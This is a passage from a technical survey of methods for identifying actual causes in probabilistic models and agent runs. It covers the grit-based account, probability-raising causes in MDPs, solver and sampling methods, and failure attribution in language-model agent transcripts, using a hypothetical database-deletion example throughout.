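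Fatemi and colleagues were more interested in choosing treatments than in explaining deaths. They proposed that the probability of choosing a treatment should be no more than 1 minus the grit that follows it. Under that rule, the database agent may skip the backup with probability up to 0.9, and it skips it with probability 0.6. After a skip, it may run the broad command with probability up to 0.5, but it runs it with probability 0.7. Both choices raise grit and so count as causes of the loss, but only the second breaks the rule.

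### Dividing a rise among several variables

When several variables change at once, the third condition requires a separate contribution for each. Fatemi and Gowda calculate these with their "decomposition lemma". It treats the state as a *diffusion*, a random process that moves continuously, with an average direction for each variable and random fluctuations around it. A standard rule for such processes, Itô's lemma, splits the expected change in grit into three kinds of term:

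- For each variable, its average movement multiplied by the slope of grit in that variable.
- For each variable, the effect of its own fluctuations, which depends on how grit curves.
- For each pair of variables, the effect of fluctuations they share.

A variable's contribution is the sum of its own terms and its half of each shared one. In their experiments, Fatemi and Gowda use an approximation to the first kind, which divides the interval into small steps and adds up:

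½ × (change in the variable) × (slope of grit at the start of the step + slope at the end)

For example, suppose an agent with a backup has sent a delete command and has no more choices to make. During one interval, a fault raises the chance that the command will hit the table from 0.1 to 0.5, while a repair lowers the chance of a failed restore from 0.2 to 0.1. Grit is the product of the two chances, so it rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The slope of grit in either variable is simply the value of the other. With a single step, the contributions are:

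- Fault: ½ × 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.06
- Repair: ½ × (−0.1) × (0.1 + 0.5) = −0.03

They add up to the total rise of 0.03. The fault meets the third condition because 0.06 is larger than 0.03.

This calculation assumes that the two chances changed steadily together. If the fault had been complete before the repair began, the contributions would have been 0.08 and −0.05. In the opposite order, they would have been 0.04 and −0.01. An investigator whose log shows only the states before and after can't tell which of these paths occurred, so using a straight line between the two states is the investigator's choice. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the command hit the table, the intermediate points on that line don't correspond to any real state.

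Fatemi and Gowda show that the contributions add up to the total change, that variables with identical roles get equal contributions if they move in the same way, and that a variable with no link to the outcome gets zero. These properties resemble the ones that define the Shapley value.

The last property is meant to separate causes from correlations. Suppose every broad command also turns on a warning light. The light comes on before the loss and often accompanies it. But once the command is fixed, the light makes no difference to grit, so its contribution is zero.

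That argument works for true grit but is less secure when an algorithm has learned grit from data. If the light and the broad command always appear together in the recorded runs, the data can't show which one raises the risk, and the learned value of grit may depend partly on the light. Fatemi and Gowda avoid drawing a causal graph by assuming that the state is complete and that the algorithm has learned how grit depends on each part of the state. Those assumptions supply much of the information a graph would contain.

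### Sufficient and necessary causes

Once grit reaches 1, it stays there until the outcome occurs, whatever the agent does and however chance turns out. Fatemi and Gowda call this the "unity proposition" and use it to define a *sufficient cause* as a cause that leaves grit at 1. In the database run, the hit is a sufficient cause, but the skip and the broad command are not.

A *necessary cause* is one that every possible path from a given state to the outcome passes through. From the start of the database example, the records can be lost without a skip, if the agent takes a backup and the restore fails. They can also be lost without the broad command, because the narrow one may hit the table. They can't be lost without a hit, so only the hit is a necessary cause.

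This test differs from but-for dependence in a single run. In the recorded run, a backup would have saved the records with probability 0.9, so the loss probably depended on skipping the backup. But skipping it isn't necessary for the loss on every path, because in some other runs the agent takes a backup and loses the records anyway.

Fatemi and Gowda also give a formula for necessity. A cause A is necessary at a state if:

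reachability of A is 0 ⟹ reachability of B is 0

This formula is too weak if we evaluate it at a single state. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. At the start of the database example, the agent can still choose the broad command, so that command's reachability is 1, not 0. The first part is therefore false, and the formula holds whatever the narrow command might do. The skip passes for the same reason. Any cause that is still possible at the chosen state would count as necessary.

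The verbal definition suggests a better calculation. We treat every run that reaches A as ending harmlessly there, then find the highest remaining probability of the outcome. If that probability is 0, every path to the outcome passes through A. In the database example, it is 0.05 for the skip, 0.1 for the broad command and 0 for the hit, which matches the verbal definition.

### Pong

Fatemi and Gowda first tried their method on the Atari game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The outcome was losing a point, and they asked why this happens if the player doesn't move the paddle. They trained a standard deep reinforcement learning network for 50 million steps, with a reward of −1 for losing a point. Each state consisted of four consecutive screens of 84 by 84 pixels. They measured how the network's estimate of grit depended on each pixel.

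From frame 48, fewer and fewer actions could still lead to a catch, and grit rose. The method identified frame 49 as the last point at which the paddle should have moved, and traced the rise to the pixels showing the ball's movement. The change from frame 50 to frame 51 counted as a sufficient cause. Fatemi and Gowda add that anyone can confirm, by playing the game step by step, that frame 50 is already too late. If so, the true value of grit was already 1 at frame 50, and the learned estimate seems to have reached it one frame late.

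By this analysis, the ball's movements caused the lost point. The paddle's failure to move can't appear among the causes, though most people would mention it, because a still paddle doesn't change any pixels. To include it, the investigator would have to add the player's actions to the analysis.

### Insulin and low blood glucose

The second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. It tracks the simulated patient's blood glucose and 12 other signals for glucose and insulin in different parts of the body. The patient can inject insulin or eat. The outcome was hypoglycaemia, defined as blood glucose below 70 mg/dL. Fatemi and Gowda generated 24-hour records for one simulated patient, with a reading every minute, and trained a small network to estimate grit from them.

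In one run, the patient took insulin once and became hypoglycaemic at minute 312. Grit had risen at minute 180, and the decomposition attributed the whole rise to the signal for insulin just under the skin. An injection makes that signal jump, so Fatemi and Gowda treat it as a stand-in for the injection and conclude that the injection caused the hypoglycaemia.

In another run, the patient took several doses of insulin and several meals. Insulin raised grit at minute 180 and again at minute 510, but after the first rise, grit fell below its earlier level before hypoglycaemia occurred. The second condition therefore excluded the dose at minute 180, leaving the dose at minute 510 as the only cause.

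This answer is plausible, but the network may not have been estimating grit. It learned the average risk under the schedule of insulin and meals that produced the data, and Fatemi and Gowda assume that this schedule was close to the best possible. That is hard to accept, because the schedule was partly random and they chose some of its settings to produce excessive insulin. In the database example, the same assumption would give a starting risk of 0.24 instead of 0.01.

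True grit might have risen much less after an injection, because the patient could have offset the insulin by eating. The experiment made this easier by counting runs that ended in dangerously *high* blood glucose as having avoided the outcome.

### What the experiments leave untested

Fatemi and Gowda did not compare their method with any other. They argue that no existing method could handle these examples, partly because structural models of such systems would be too large, and partly because the alternative to an event is often unclear. If blood glucose rises to 120, for instance, the alternative might be a rise to 80, 90 or 100.

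The argument is weaker for an insulin injection, because the obvious alternative is not to inject. Fatemi and Gowda also reproduce the simulator's equations in an appendix, so they could have rerun the second day without the early dose and checked whether hypoglycaemia still occurred at the same time. The experiments show that the method gives reasonable answers in three runs, but not that those answers are more accurate than those of a but-for test.

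Fatemi and Gowda also object that the Halpern-Pearl definition makes every cause both necessary and sufficient. But Suzy's throw counts as a cause under that definition even though the bottle would have broken without it. In comparing the two accounts, they assume that any facts the investigator holds fixed come no later than the candidate cause, or that later ones can safely be ignored. In Suzy's case, the fact that matters is that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, which comes after her throw.

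Fatemi and Gowda acknowledge two main limitations. Their mathematics uses only the averages and variances of the randomness, and it assumes that the state contains all the relevant information. The first could matter for sudden events, such as a command being run on a table, which a continuous process can only approximate. The second is a problem for anyone working from an ordinary log, because leaving a variable such as the system's configuration out of the state can make a skipped backup look more dangerous than it was.

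### When the safest action does the damage

Grit before a decision is calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose the safest action available, so an action can raise grit only if a safer one was available.

This gives an awkward result when a scheduled purge will run unless the agent runs the broad command. The command would destroy the table with probability 0.5, and the purge would destroy it with probability 0.8, so grit is 0.5 before the agent acts. If the agent runs the command, grit stays at 0.5. If the command then hits the table and the records are lost, the hit counts as a cause of the loss, but running the command does not.

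The verdict also depends on options the agent never used. In the original database example, the broad command is a cause because it raises grit from 0.1 to 0.5. If the company had removed the narrow command from the system, grit would already have been 0.5 after the skip, and running the broad command would not have raised it. Yet the agent would have run the same command and destroyed the same table in the same way. This is odd for a process account, because one of the central beliefs about production that Hall lists is that whether a process is causal doesn't depend on what else is happening nearby.

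Running the command can cause the loss even if it was not a mistake. A defender could reply that there is little point in blaming a decision when every alternative was at least as dangerous, but that reply is about blame rather than causation.

Using the minimum also misses causes that work through predictable mistakes. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the labels on the two commands after the agent skips the backup. The agent tries to run the narrow command but runs the broad one. Someone who knew about the swap could still have run the narrow command, so grit stays at 0.1 when the labels change. On this measure, the agent's choice is therefore a cause but the mislabelling is not.

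Fatemi and Gowda note that an investigator can instead assume a fixed policy for later actions. If the agent is assumed to always follow the labels, the swap raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.5 and counts as a cause. This doesn't solve the problem of the purge, because if there was any chance that the agent would leave the disk alone, the risk before its decision was above 0.5, and running the command lowered the risk.

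### When the risk falls for an unrelated reason

Another variant of the database example tests the requirement that grit stay up. After step 1, a lock appears on the customer table with probability 0.1. The lock divides the chance of a hit by 20, to 0.025 for the broad command and 0.005 for the narrow one. In the run, the agent skips the backup, the lock appears, and the agent runs the broad command, which hits the table.

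| Point in the run | Grit |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00905 |
| After skipping the backup | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0905 |
| After the lock appears | 0.005 |
| After choosing the broad command | 0.025 |
| After the hit | 1 |

Skipping the backup multiplies the risk of loss by ten, but the lock then brings that risk below its starting level. Under the second condition, the skip therefore did not cause the loss. This seems wrong, because a backup would have saved the records with probability 0.9, just as in the original run. The lock made a hit less likely but did not replace the missing backup.

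The early insulin dose looks similar, but if grit fell because the body had used up the insulin, the dose no longer had any effect. In the database run, the skip still had its full effect after the lock appeared; grit was 0.005 then, ten times what it would have been with a backup (0.0005). The condition can't distinguish the two cases because it compares grit with its *earlier* level, not with the level it would have had without the event. Making the second comparison would bring back the counterfactual question that the account was designed to avoid.

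The skip would count as a cause under two other readings of the condition. First, since the condition refers to expected grit, an investigator could average over everything that might have happened after the skip. That average would have stayed high, because the lock usually doesn't appear. But Fatemi and Gowda excluded the early insulin dose by looking at grit in the recorded run, not at an average. The second reading comes from an appendix, where they restate the conditions without requiring grit to stay up. That version counts both the skip and the early dose as causes.

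The method of working backwards through recorded actions, which *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) also uses, has a similar requirement that creates fewer problems. It requires the outcome itself to last, rather than the raised risk, so a temporary fall in risk does not rule out any cause.

### The second thrower

Fatemi and Gowda claim that their account also handles late preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome just before a backup would have. They argue, as they do for correlated events, that the backup has no link to the outcome and so contributes nothing to grit.

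That argument fails when Suzy throws first, Billy throws second, and each has a 0.9 chance of being on target. Once Suzy has thrown, grit is 0.9. Billy's throw raises it to 0.99, because his rock could break the bottle if hers misses. Her rock then hits the bottle, and grit goes to 1. Billy's throw came before the breaking, it alone raised grit to 0.99, and grit never fell back. It therefore meets all three conditions and counts as a cause, even though his rock never touched the bottle.

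The link between Billy's throw and the bottle exists when he throws and disappears only when Suzy's rock arrives. By then grit has already reached 1, so no fall in grit rules out his throw as a cause.

If neither of them ever misses, the verdict depends on who throws first. When Suzy does, her throw takes grit to 1 and Billy's can't raise it any further, so only hers is a cause. If Billy throws first but from further away, Suzy's rock can still arrive before his. In that case his throw takes grit to 1, which makes it a sufficient cause, and hers doesn't raise grit at all, so the account rejects her throw as a cause even though her rock broke the bottle.

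Describing the outcome more precisely would help here, because Billy's throw doesn't make it any more likely that the bottle will be broken by the moment Suzy's rock arrives. Fatemi and Gowda attach a time interval to every event, but in both experiments they calculate the risk that the outcome will occur at any time before the run ends. A precise time also wouldn't distinguish between two shots that reach their target together.

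The account does better in only some of the cases where a backup fails before the outcome occurs. In the example of the two gunmen and the vase, suppose the second man's bullet goes wide a moment before the first man's bullet shatters the vase. The second shot raised grit from 0.5 to 0.75, but grit returned to 0.5 when the bullet went wide, so the account does not count the shot as a cause. If the man who missed had fired first, grit would have been 0 before his shot, since the other man might not have fired. Grit would never have returned to 0, so the account would count his shot as a cause.

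No one appears to have published a reply to Fatemi and Gowda or used grit to find causes in a later study. Other researchers have continued to bring process theories into reinforcement learning. *Reframing attention as a reinforcement learning problem for causal discovery* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that links two objects only while they are interacting, such as when two balls collide. A record of these links would show that Suzy's rock touched the bottle and Billy's didn't, which a record of risk doesn't show. But the paper uses the links to model how objects affect one another, and doesn't give a rule for deciding which object caused a particular outcome.

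## Searching a probabilistic model for causes by computer

Learned estimates of grit can be wrong, but an investigator who knows every transition probability can calculate the risks exactly and have a computer check every candidate cause. Researchers have developed several such searches. Most find states that tend to lead to the outcome, so showing what caused the outcome of one recorded run takes a further step.

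### Raising the risk under every policy

Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, define a cause as a set of states that a run enters before the outcome and that makes the outcome more likely. How likely the outcome is depends on the agent's policy, so they require the increase under every policy that has some chance of entering the set. There are two versions of the condition:

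- *Global*: P(outcome | the run enters the set) > P(outcome).
- *Strict*: for each state in the set, P(outcome | the run enters the set at that state) > P(outcome).

Any set that meets the strict condition also meets the global one, and for a single state the two are the same. There are infinitely many policies, but Baier and colleagues show that a computer can test a single state as follows:

1. Find the state's grit, the lowest risk that the agent could secure from there.
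2. Change the model so that every run entering the state ends in the outcome with exactly that probability.
3. Find the highest probability of the outcome that any policy gives from the start of the changed model.
4. Accept the state if its grit is higher than this maximum, and reject it if its grit is lower. If they are equal, reject it if a policy that achieves the maximum can pass through the state.

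To test the broad command in the database example, we need to add a state that records which command the agent chose. The results are:

| State | Grit | Highest probability from the start | Is it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.1 | 0.1, by entering this state | No |
| No backup, broad command chosen | 0.5 | 0.5, by entering this state | No |
| Hit without a backup | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Hit with a backup | 0.1 | 0.5, by avoiding this state | No |

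Skipping the backup does not count as a cause because the agent can choose to do it with certainty. Under a policy that always skips, the probability of a loss given a skip equals the overall probability of a loss, so skipping does not raise it. The same reasoning rules out the broad command and any other state that the agent can be sure of entering. A hit without a backup can count as a cause because no policy makes it certain.

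A hit with a backup passes the test under every deterministic policy that can lead to it, because the probability of a loss is 0.1 after the hit and at most 0.05 before the run begins. It fails under the agent's own random policy, where the probability of a loss before the run begins is 0.24, mostly because of runs without a backup. Baier and colleagues use a similar example to show that checking only deterministic policies isn't enough.

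This result is awkward for anyone investigating a run in which the restore failed, because the loss wouldn't have happened without the hit. The global condition gives a better answer if we treat the two hit states as one set. The records can't be lost without a hit, and no policy makes a hit more than 50 percent likely, so a loss is always at least twice as likely given a hit as at the start. Baier and colleagues recommend the strict condition for finding states to avoid, and the global one for cases such as a monitor that can't distinguish certain states. A monitor that detects hits but not whether a backup exists would have to treat the two hit states as one set.

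### Using what is known about the agent

Requiring an increase under every policy leaves some outcomes with no causes. Baier and colleagues therefore suggest considering only some policies, for example those that fit the actions recorded in a log.

In the database example, this doesn't help with the agent's decisions. If we consider only policies that skip the backup and run the broad command, both choices become certain, and neither can raise the probability of a loss. If we use the agent's known random policy, the probability of a loss is 0.38 after a skip and 0.24 overall, so the skip is a cause. So whether the skip counts as a cause depends on whether the policy left some chance of taking a backup, even though the recorded run is the same.

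Baier and colleagues describe a better way to test an action. They make two copies of the model, one in which the agent must take the action and one in which it can't, and add a new starting state that leads to each copy with probability 0.5. The action raises the risk if, under every policy, the outcome is more likely after entering the copy that requires the action than it is on average over the two copies. For the broad command after a skip, the probability is 0.5 against an average of 0.3, so the command passes the test. The skip raises the probability least when the agent would run the narrow command without a backup and the broad one with a backup. Even then, the probability is 0.1 against an average of 0.075, so the skip passes too.

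This worst case can still exclude a plausible cause. If restores failed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, a broad command with a backup would lose the records with probability 0.15. The skip would then fail the comparison, at 0.1 against 0.125, even though skipping the backup would more than triple the risk with either command.

### How much of the outcome a cause covers

A state may raise the risk a great deal but be involved in few of the losses. Baier and colleagues borrow four measures from statistics to describe this:

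- *Precision* is the probability of the outcome once the run has entered the set.
- *Recall* is the probability that the run entered the set, given that the outcome occurred.
- The *coverage ratio* is the probability of the outcome with the cause divided by the probability of the outcome without it.
- The *f-score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

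Under the database agent's own policy, they have these values:

| Cause | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the backup | 0.38 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.54 |
| Hit without a backup | 1 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.97 |
| Either kind of hit | 0.64 | 1 | Infinite | 0.78 |

When the policy is unknown, Baier and colleagues use the worst value that any policy gives. A hit without a backup then has a recall of 0, because an agent that always takes a backup can lose the records only after a hit with a backup. If the cause is taken to be a hit of either kind, recall stays at 1, but the f-score falls to 0.18.

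A computer can test the strict condition, and calculate all these measures for a given cause, in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It can also quickly check whether an outcome has any cause, because if a set of states meets the global condition, at least one state in it meets the condition on its own.

The global condition is harder to check. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) showed only that the check can be done with a polynomial amount of memory, which may still take impractically long. The later paper proves that the problem is in coNP, so whenever a set fails the condition, there is a short proof of the failure that a computer can check quickly.

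For strict causes, a computer can find the set with the highest recall in polynomial time. For global causes, deciding whether any set reaches a given recall or f-score is NP-hard, even for a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. So there is probably no method that is fast on every model.

### Handing the definition to a solver

Rafieioskouei and colleagues write Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition as a formula that compares two copies of a Markov chain without cycles. In one copy the run reaches the cause and then the outcome, and in the other it reaches the outcome without the cause. The copies must agree on any facts the investigator wants to hold fixed. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then searches for a description of the cause that makes the formula true.

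Their main example is a car in a valley that fails if it stops before reaching the top of a hill. From the start, it moves with probability 0.5 to a state with position 0.3 and velocity 0.01, where it continues to accelerate. Otherwise it moves to position 0.4 with velocity 0.03 and stops accelerating. The probabilities of failing by each route are:

- Through position 0.3: 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.345
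- Through position 0.4: 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15

Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, the method identifies the state at position 0.3 as the cause of failure.

The printed formula doesn't match this calculation. Its left side is the probability of reaching a cause from which failure is still possible, which is 0.5 here, not 0.345. The two give different results in the database example. The agent takes a backup with probability 0.4, and a loss is still possible afterwards. It loses the records without a backup with probability 0.228. Because 0.4 is greater than 0.228, the printed formula would make taking a backup a cause of the loss if both copies began at the start of the run. Under the calculation in the car example, the comparison is 0.015 against 0.228, so taking a backup is not a cause.

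The calculation has its own problem, because it includes how often each route occurs. If the car reached position 0.3 with probability only 0.2, the comparison would be 0.138 against 0.24. That state would then no longer be a cause, even though the car would still be more than twice as likely to fail from there as from position 0.4. Similarly, skipping the backup would not count as a cause for an agent that did so in fewer than one run in 11. Fenton-Glynn's own definition avoids this because it sets the event and its alternative by intervention, so how often the agent chooses each doesn't matter.

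The two copies also contain only sequences of events that are possible in the model. In the purge variant, the purge always runs if the agent leaves the disk alone. Fenton-Glynn holds the purge at "did not run" by intervention, but the solver cannot do this because the Markov chain has no path in which the agent leaves the disk alone and the purge does not run.

### Coarsening the model to save time

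Because the solver can be slow on large models, Rafieioskouei and colleagues first group similar states. States in a group may have different transition probabilities, so each group has a range of possible risks. The method accepts a cause only if the lowest possible risk with the cause exceeds the highest possible risk without it. Any cause it finds is also a cause in the full model. If it finds none, it splits a group and tries again.

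In the car example, the first grouping gives 0.1 against 0.15 for the group containing the state at position 0.3, so the method can't accept it. The risk of failure within that group ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Splitting the group into three recovers the original comparison of 0.345 against 0.15.

They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, an F-16 autopilot and larger versions of the car problem. The simulators were deterministic, so they added noise with randomly generated probabilities. The table shows the largest model in each case, using the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split.

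| Case | States | Time on the full model | Time with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| F-16, reaching a target speed | 13,842 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6 minutes 36 seconds |
| F-16, reaching a target altitude | 6,535 | 2 hours 4 minutes | 5 minutes 20 seconds |

Grouping sometimes made the search slower on small models. The number of states does not predict search time well. Searching a lunar lander model with 14,200 states took 37 seconds without grouping, while searching the F-16 model, which is about the same size, took hours because its runs were longer and branched less.

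In one F-16 case, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The method identified the cause of failure as a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet and exact values for airspeed, angle of attack, pitch and G-force. From that state the aircraft was certain to break its G-force limit, while from a similar state at 1,241 feet it failed with probability 0.19. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that turbulence had made the aircraft climb quickly, which led the autopilot to correct abruptly. They drew that explanation from their own study of the dynamics, as the solver returned only the five values, with no indication of which ones mattered.

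For the lunar lander, the method identified a state to the right of the landing pad. From a state slightly higher and nearer the centre, the lander still failed with probability 0.76. An engineer would probably want to know why the lander had drifted to the right.

### From a model to a recorded run

Rafieioskouei and colleagues call the results actual causes, but their method doesn't take a recorded run as input. Fenton-Glynn requires that the event and the outcome both occurred. The formula requires only that both could occur from *some* starting state, and it compares that state with *every* starting state for the other copy. Taken literally, the formula includes starting states in which the car has already failed, where the probability of failure is 1 and can't be exceeded. In the worked example, both copies start from the car's initial position.

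Even with that correction, the answer would be the same for a database run that lost the records and for one that kept them. An investigator could add a check that the recorded run passed through the cause and ended in the outcome, but a run can pass this check even if the supposed cause didn't produce the outcome. Suppose the agent skips the backup and runs the broad command, the command misses, and a rare disk fault then destroys the records. The run passes the check because it went through a state that raises the risk of a loss and ended in a loss, but the command didn't cause the loss. Fenton-Glynn excludes this case by holding the miss fixed, which the formula doesn't do.

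The causes that Baier and colleagues define have the same limitation, because they describe the whole model. Their recall measure counts any loss that follows a cause, including a loss like this one.

### Averaging over what might be held fixed

The sampling method that Urbaniak and colleagues published in 2026 uses the facts of a particular case. It averages over the hidden noise, the sets of events to hold fixed, the combinations of candidate causes to change, and the alternative values for those candidates. For each sample, it checks whether the outcome still occurs when the candidates keep their actual values, and whether it changes when they take the alternative values. The investigator chooses how to weight the combinations and alternatives, and how to turn the results into a score.

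The score includes two older approaches as special cases. With suitable weights, it can reproduce Halpern's verdicts. When the variables are yes-or-no and nothing is held fixed, it becomes Pearl's measure of the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

Urbaniak and colleagues use the example of a bank that discriminates against women to show the advantage of combining the two. The bank checks the credit of 90 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan with probability 0.05, and a woman who passes gets one with probability 0.9. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her.

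Alice would have got the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 if she had been a man, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if her credit had been good. Pearl's measure therefore gives more weight to her credit, although the bank probably never looked at it. But if we hold fixed that she didn't fail a credit check, she would have got the loan with probability about 0.9 if she had been a man. The score includes such cases in its average, so it is higher for her gender than for her credit.

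Alice's credit still gets a positive score, because the bank might have checked it. Urbaniak and colleagues intend this, but it means a positive score doesn't always identify an actual cause. If the bank's records showed that nobody had checked her credit, then her credit would have played no part in the refusal.

A high score can be misleading for the same reason. In the recorded database run, a backup would have saved the records with probability 0.9, so an average over the hidden noise would give the skip a high score. But in one in ten such runs, the restore would have failed. In the four-variable model, the skip is not an actual cause of the loss in those runs, whatever we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues prove a link between their score and Halpern's definition, but the score is still an average over possible cases, so we can't tell from it which case occurred.

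In their experiments, the scores matched the expected verdicts in all ten checks on small models, including cases of preemption and of several sufficient causes. With a limit of 60 minutes, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables, while sampling could handle between about 73 and 145. Sampling still identified the right causes 85 percent of the time at 89 variables, roughly the number in a 44-step run with one action and one chance result per step.

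They also tried the method on models where the right answer is less clear. In a simulated epidemic, lockdown received about twice as much responsibility as masks, while a but-for test couldn't separate them. In a property valuation model trained on millions of data points, the method spread responsibility over the earlier causes of a valuation, whereas SHAP, a popular way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, concentrated it on a few variables near the end. This comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

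### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict condition (Baier and colleagues) | The full MDP | States that each raise the risk under every policy | Polynomial time |
| Global condition (Baier and colleagues) | The full MDP | Sets of states that raise the risk together | Harder to check; finding the best set is NP-hard |
| Solver (Rafieioskouei and colleagues) | A Markov chain without cycles, and a list of facts to hold fixed | A description of states that satisfies the formula | From under a second to hours; usually less with grouping |
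| Sampling (Urbaniak and colleagues) | A causal model with equations, the facts of the case, and weights | A score for each candidate cause | Up to an hour for about 73 to 145 variables |

The conditions of Baier and colleagues are the most practical choice for a company deciding what to monitor, because they need no assumptions about hidden noise and allow for an agent whose policy may change. Sampling is more suitable for explaining one loss because it uses what happened in that run. But it requires equations, and the broad command's score can depend on which of the three noise models for the delete commands is used. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that fit the data, which gives a single number but doesn't show which model is right.

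## Finding the step that made a language-model agent fail

Each run of an agent built on a large language model produces a transcript of the messages the agent wrote, the tools it called and what they returned. When a run fails, an engineer may have to search hundreds of steps for the one that caused the failure. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. It is a search for an actual cause, usually without equations that describe the agent or its surroundings.

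An error often becomes visible only after the step where it began. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right information. The mistake to fix came at step 16, when another agent compared the rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. As a result, the team answered five instead of six at step 19.

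### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs that much of the later work uses. In each run, several language-model agents took turns working on a question that required web searches, files or code. An algorithm designed some of the teams, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

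Zhang and colleagues call a mistake *decisive* if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. In that corrected run, earlier steps stay the same and later ones change "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes are decisive, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest.

This is a but-for test that assumes the agent acts correctly after the corrected step. Suppose an agent makes a small mistake at step 2 and a ruinous one at step 9. Under this assumption, correcting step 2 also removes the mistake at step 9, so the run succeeds. Read literally, the definition therefore picks step 2, even though correcting that step alone would not have prevented the failure.

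Three experts read the transcripts and judged which step was decisive, but nobody carried out these corrections. This work took the experts about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. The best method, which showed the model one step at a time until it reported a mistake, found the labelled step in 14.2 percent of cases. Choosing a step at random would have found it in 11.6 percent, and giving the model the whole transcript at once found it in only 8.7 percent. These three figures are averages over both kinds of team, and over trials with and without the correct answer to the question supplied to the model. Giving the model the whole transcript worked better for finding the responsible agent. The model then identified the agent in 53.5 percent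 of cases.

### Following errors back to their source

Accuracy has since improved, mostly because newer methods trace how one step depends on another. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later steps can look worse than the original mistake because the error carries over into them. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent many steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts instead of step 12.

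To avoid this, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a language model's internal activity to score how unusual each step is. They then use the model's attention to earlier steps to estimate which ones each later step drew on, and pass part of the later step's score back to them.

In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first work out how the task should go without looking at what the agents did along the way. They use this expectation to find suspicious steps, separate those that introduced an error from those that passed it on, and ask a model whether fixing each remaining candidate would have produced the right answer. They also extend the definition of a decisive step to a smallest *set* of steps that, if corrected, would have produced the right answer. This covers runs with two independent mistakes, where fixing either one alone would not help.

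The table shows the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method found the labelled step.

| Method | Algorithm-designed teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| One step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3 to 25.5 | 7.0 to 8.8 |
| Rafi and colleagues | 46.0 | 29.1 |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| Deng and colleagues | 48.9 to 52.7 (both together) | |

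The comparison is rough, because the researchers used different language models and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs.

Deng and colleagues score much higher, 76.3 to 80.3 percent, on 300 runs from a successor called Who&When Pro. But the simple method of showing a model the whole transcript also improves there, from about 16 percent to about 70 percent. Who&When Pro contains errors that researchers inserted, and these seem far easier to find than the ones agents make themselves.

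Some researchers call their methods causal although they never rerun an agent. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) infer a causal graph from transcripts, simulate what would have happened if each agent had performed normally, and report a step accuracy of up to 36.2 percent. They build the graph by reversing the direction of data flow between agents. This is puzzling because in their own example an agent causes a second agent to fail by passing it bad data, so causation runs in the same direction as the data.

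### When the last step is usually the right answer

A high score can also come from the way people wrote the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the transcript. The rule was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of runs, and beat every other method they tried on those sets.

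This range comes only from the three sets that Naagarajan and Streif built themselves, from agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline or shop, although *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites it as a result about existing benchmarks. The best rule of this kind scored only 12 to 16 percent on Who&When and 5 percent on a set of software repairs.

The rule did well on the customer-service runs because most of those agents failed by giving up. To find a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first change to the database after which the reference solution could no longer reach the right result. This resembles finding the step where the grit of the failure reaches 1, except that they considered only one way of succeeding. In a larger collection of 596 failures, they found such a step in only 66, or 11.1 percent. In the other runs, the agent stopped while success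 was still possible. By convention, the label in those runs is the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step.

Language models scored badly partly because nobody had told them about the convention that giving up counts as the decisive step. In one airline set, one model found the labelled step in 41 percent of the runs, which rose to 85 percent when Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention. On the failures that did have a verified decisive step, the accuracy of the last-step rule fell to near chance.

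### Rerunning the agent from a chosen step

An investigator can use replay to test a suspected cause without relying on labels. The investigator restores the run to an earlier step, changes something there and lets the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, the step may have caused the failure, but the second run may also have succeeded by chance.

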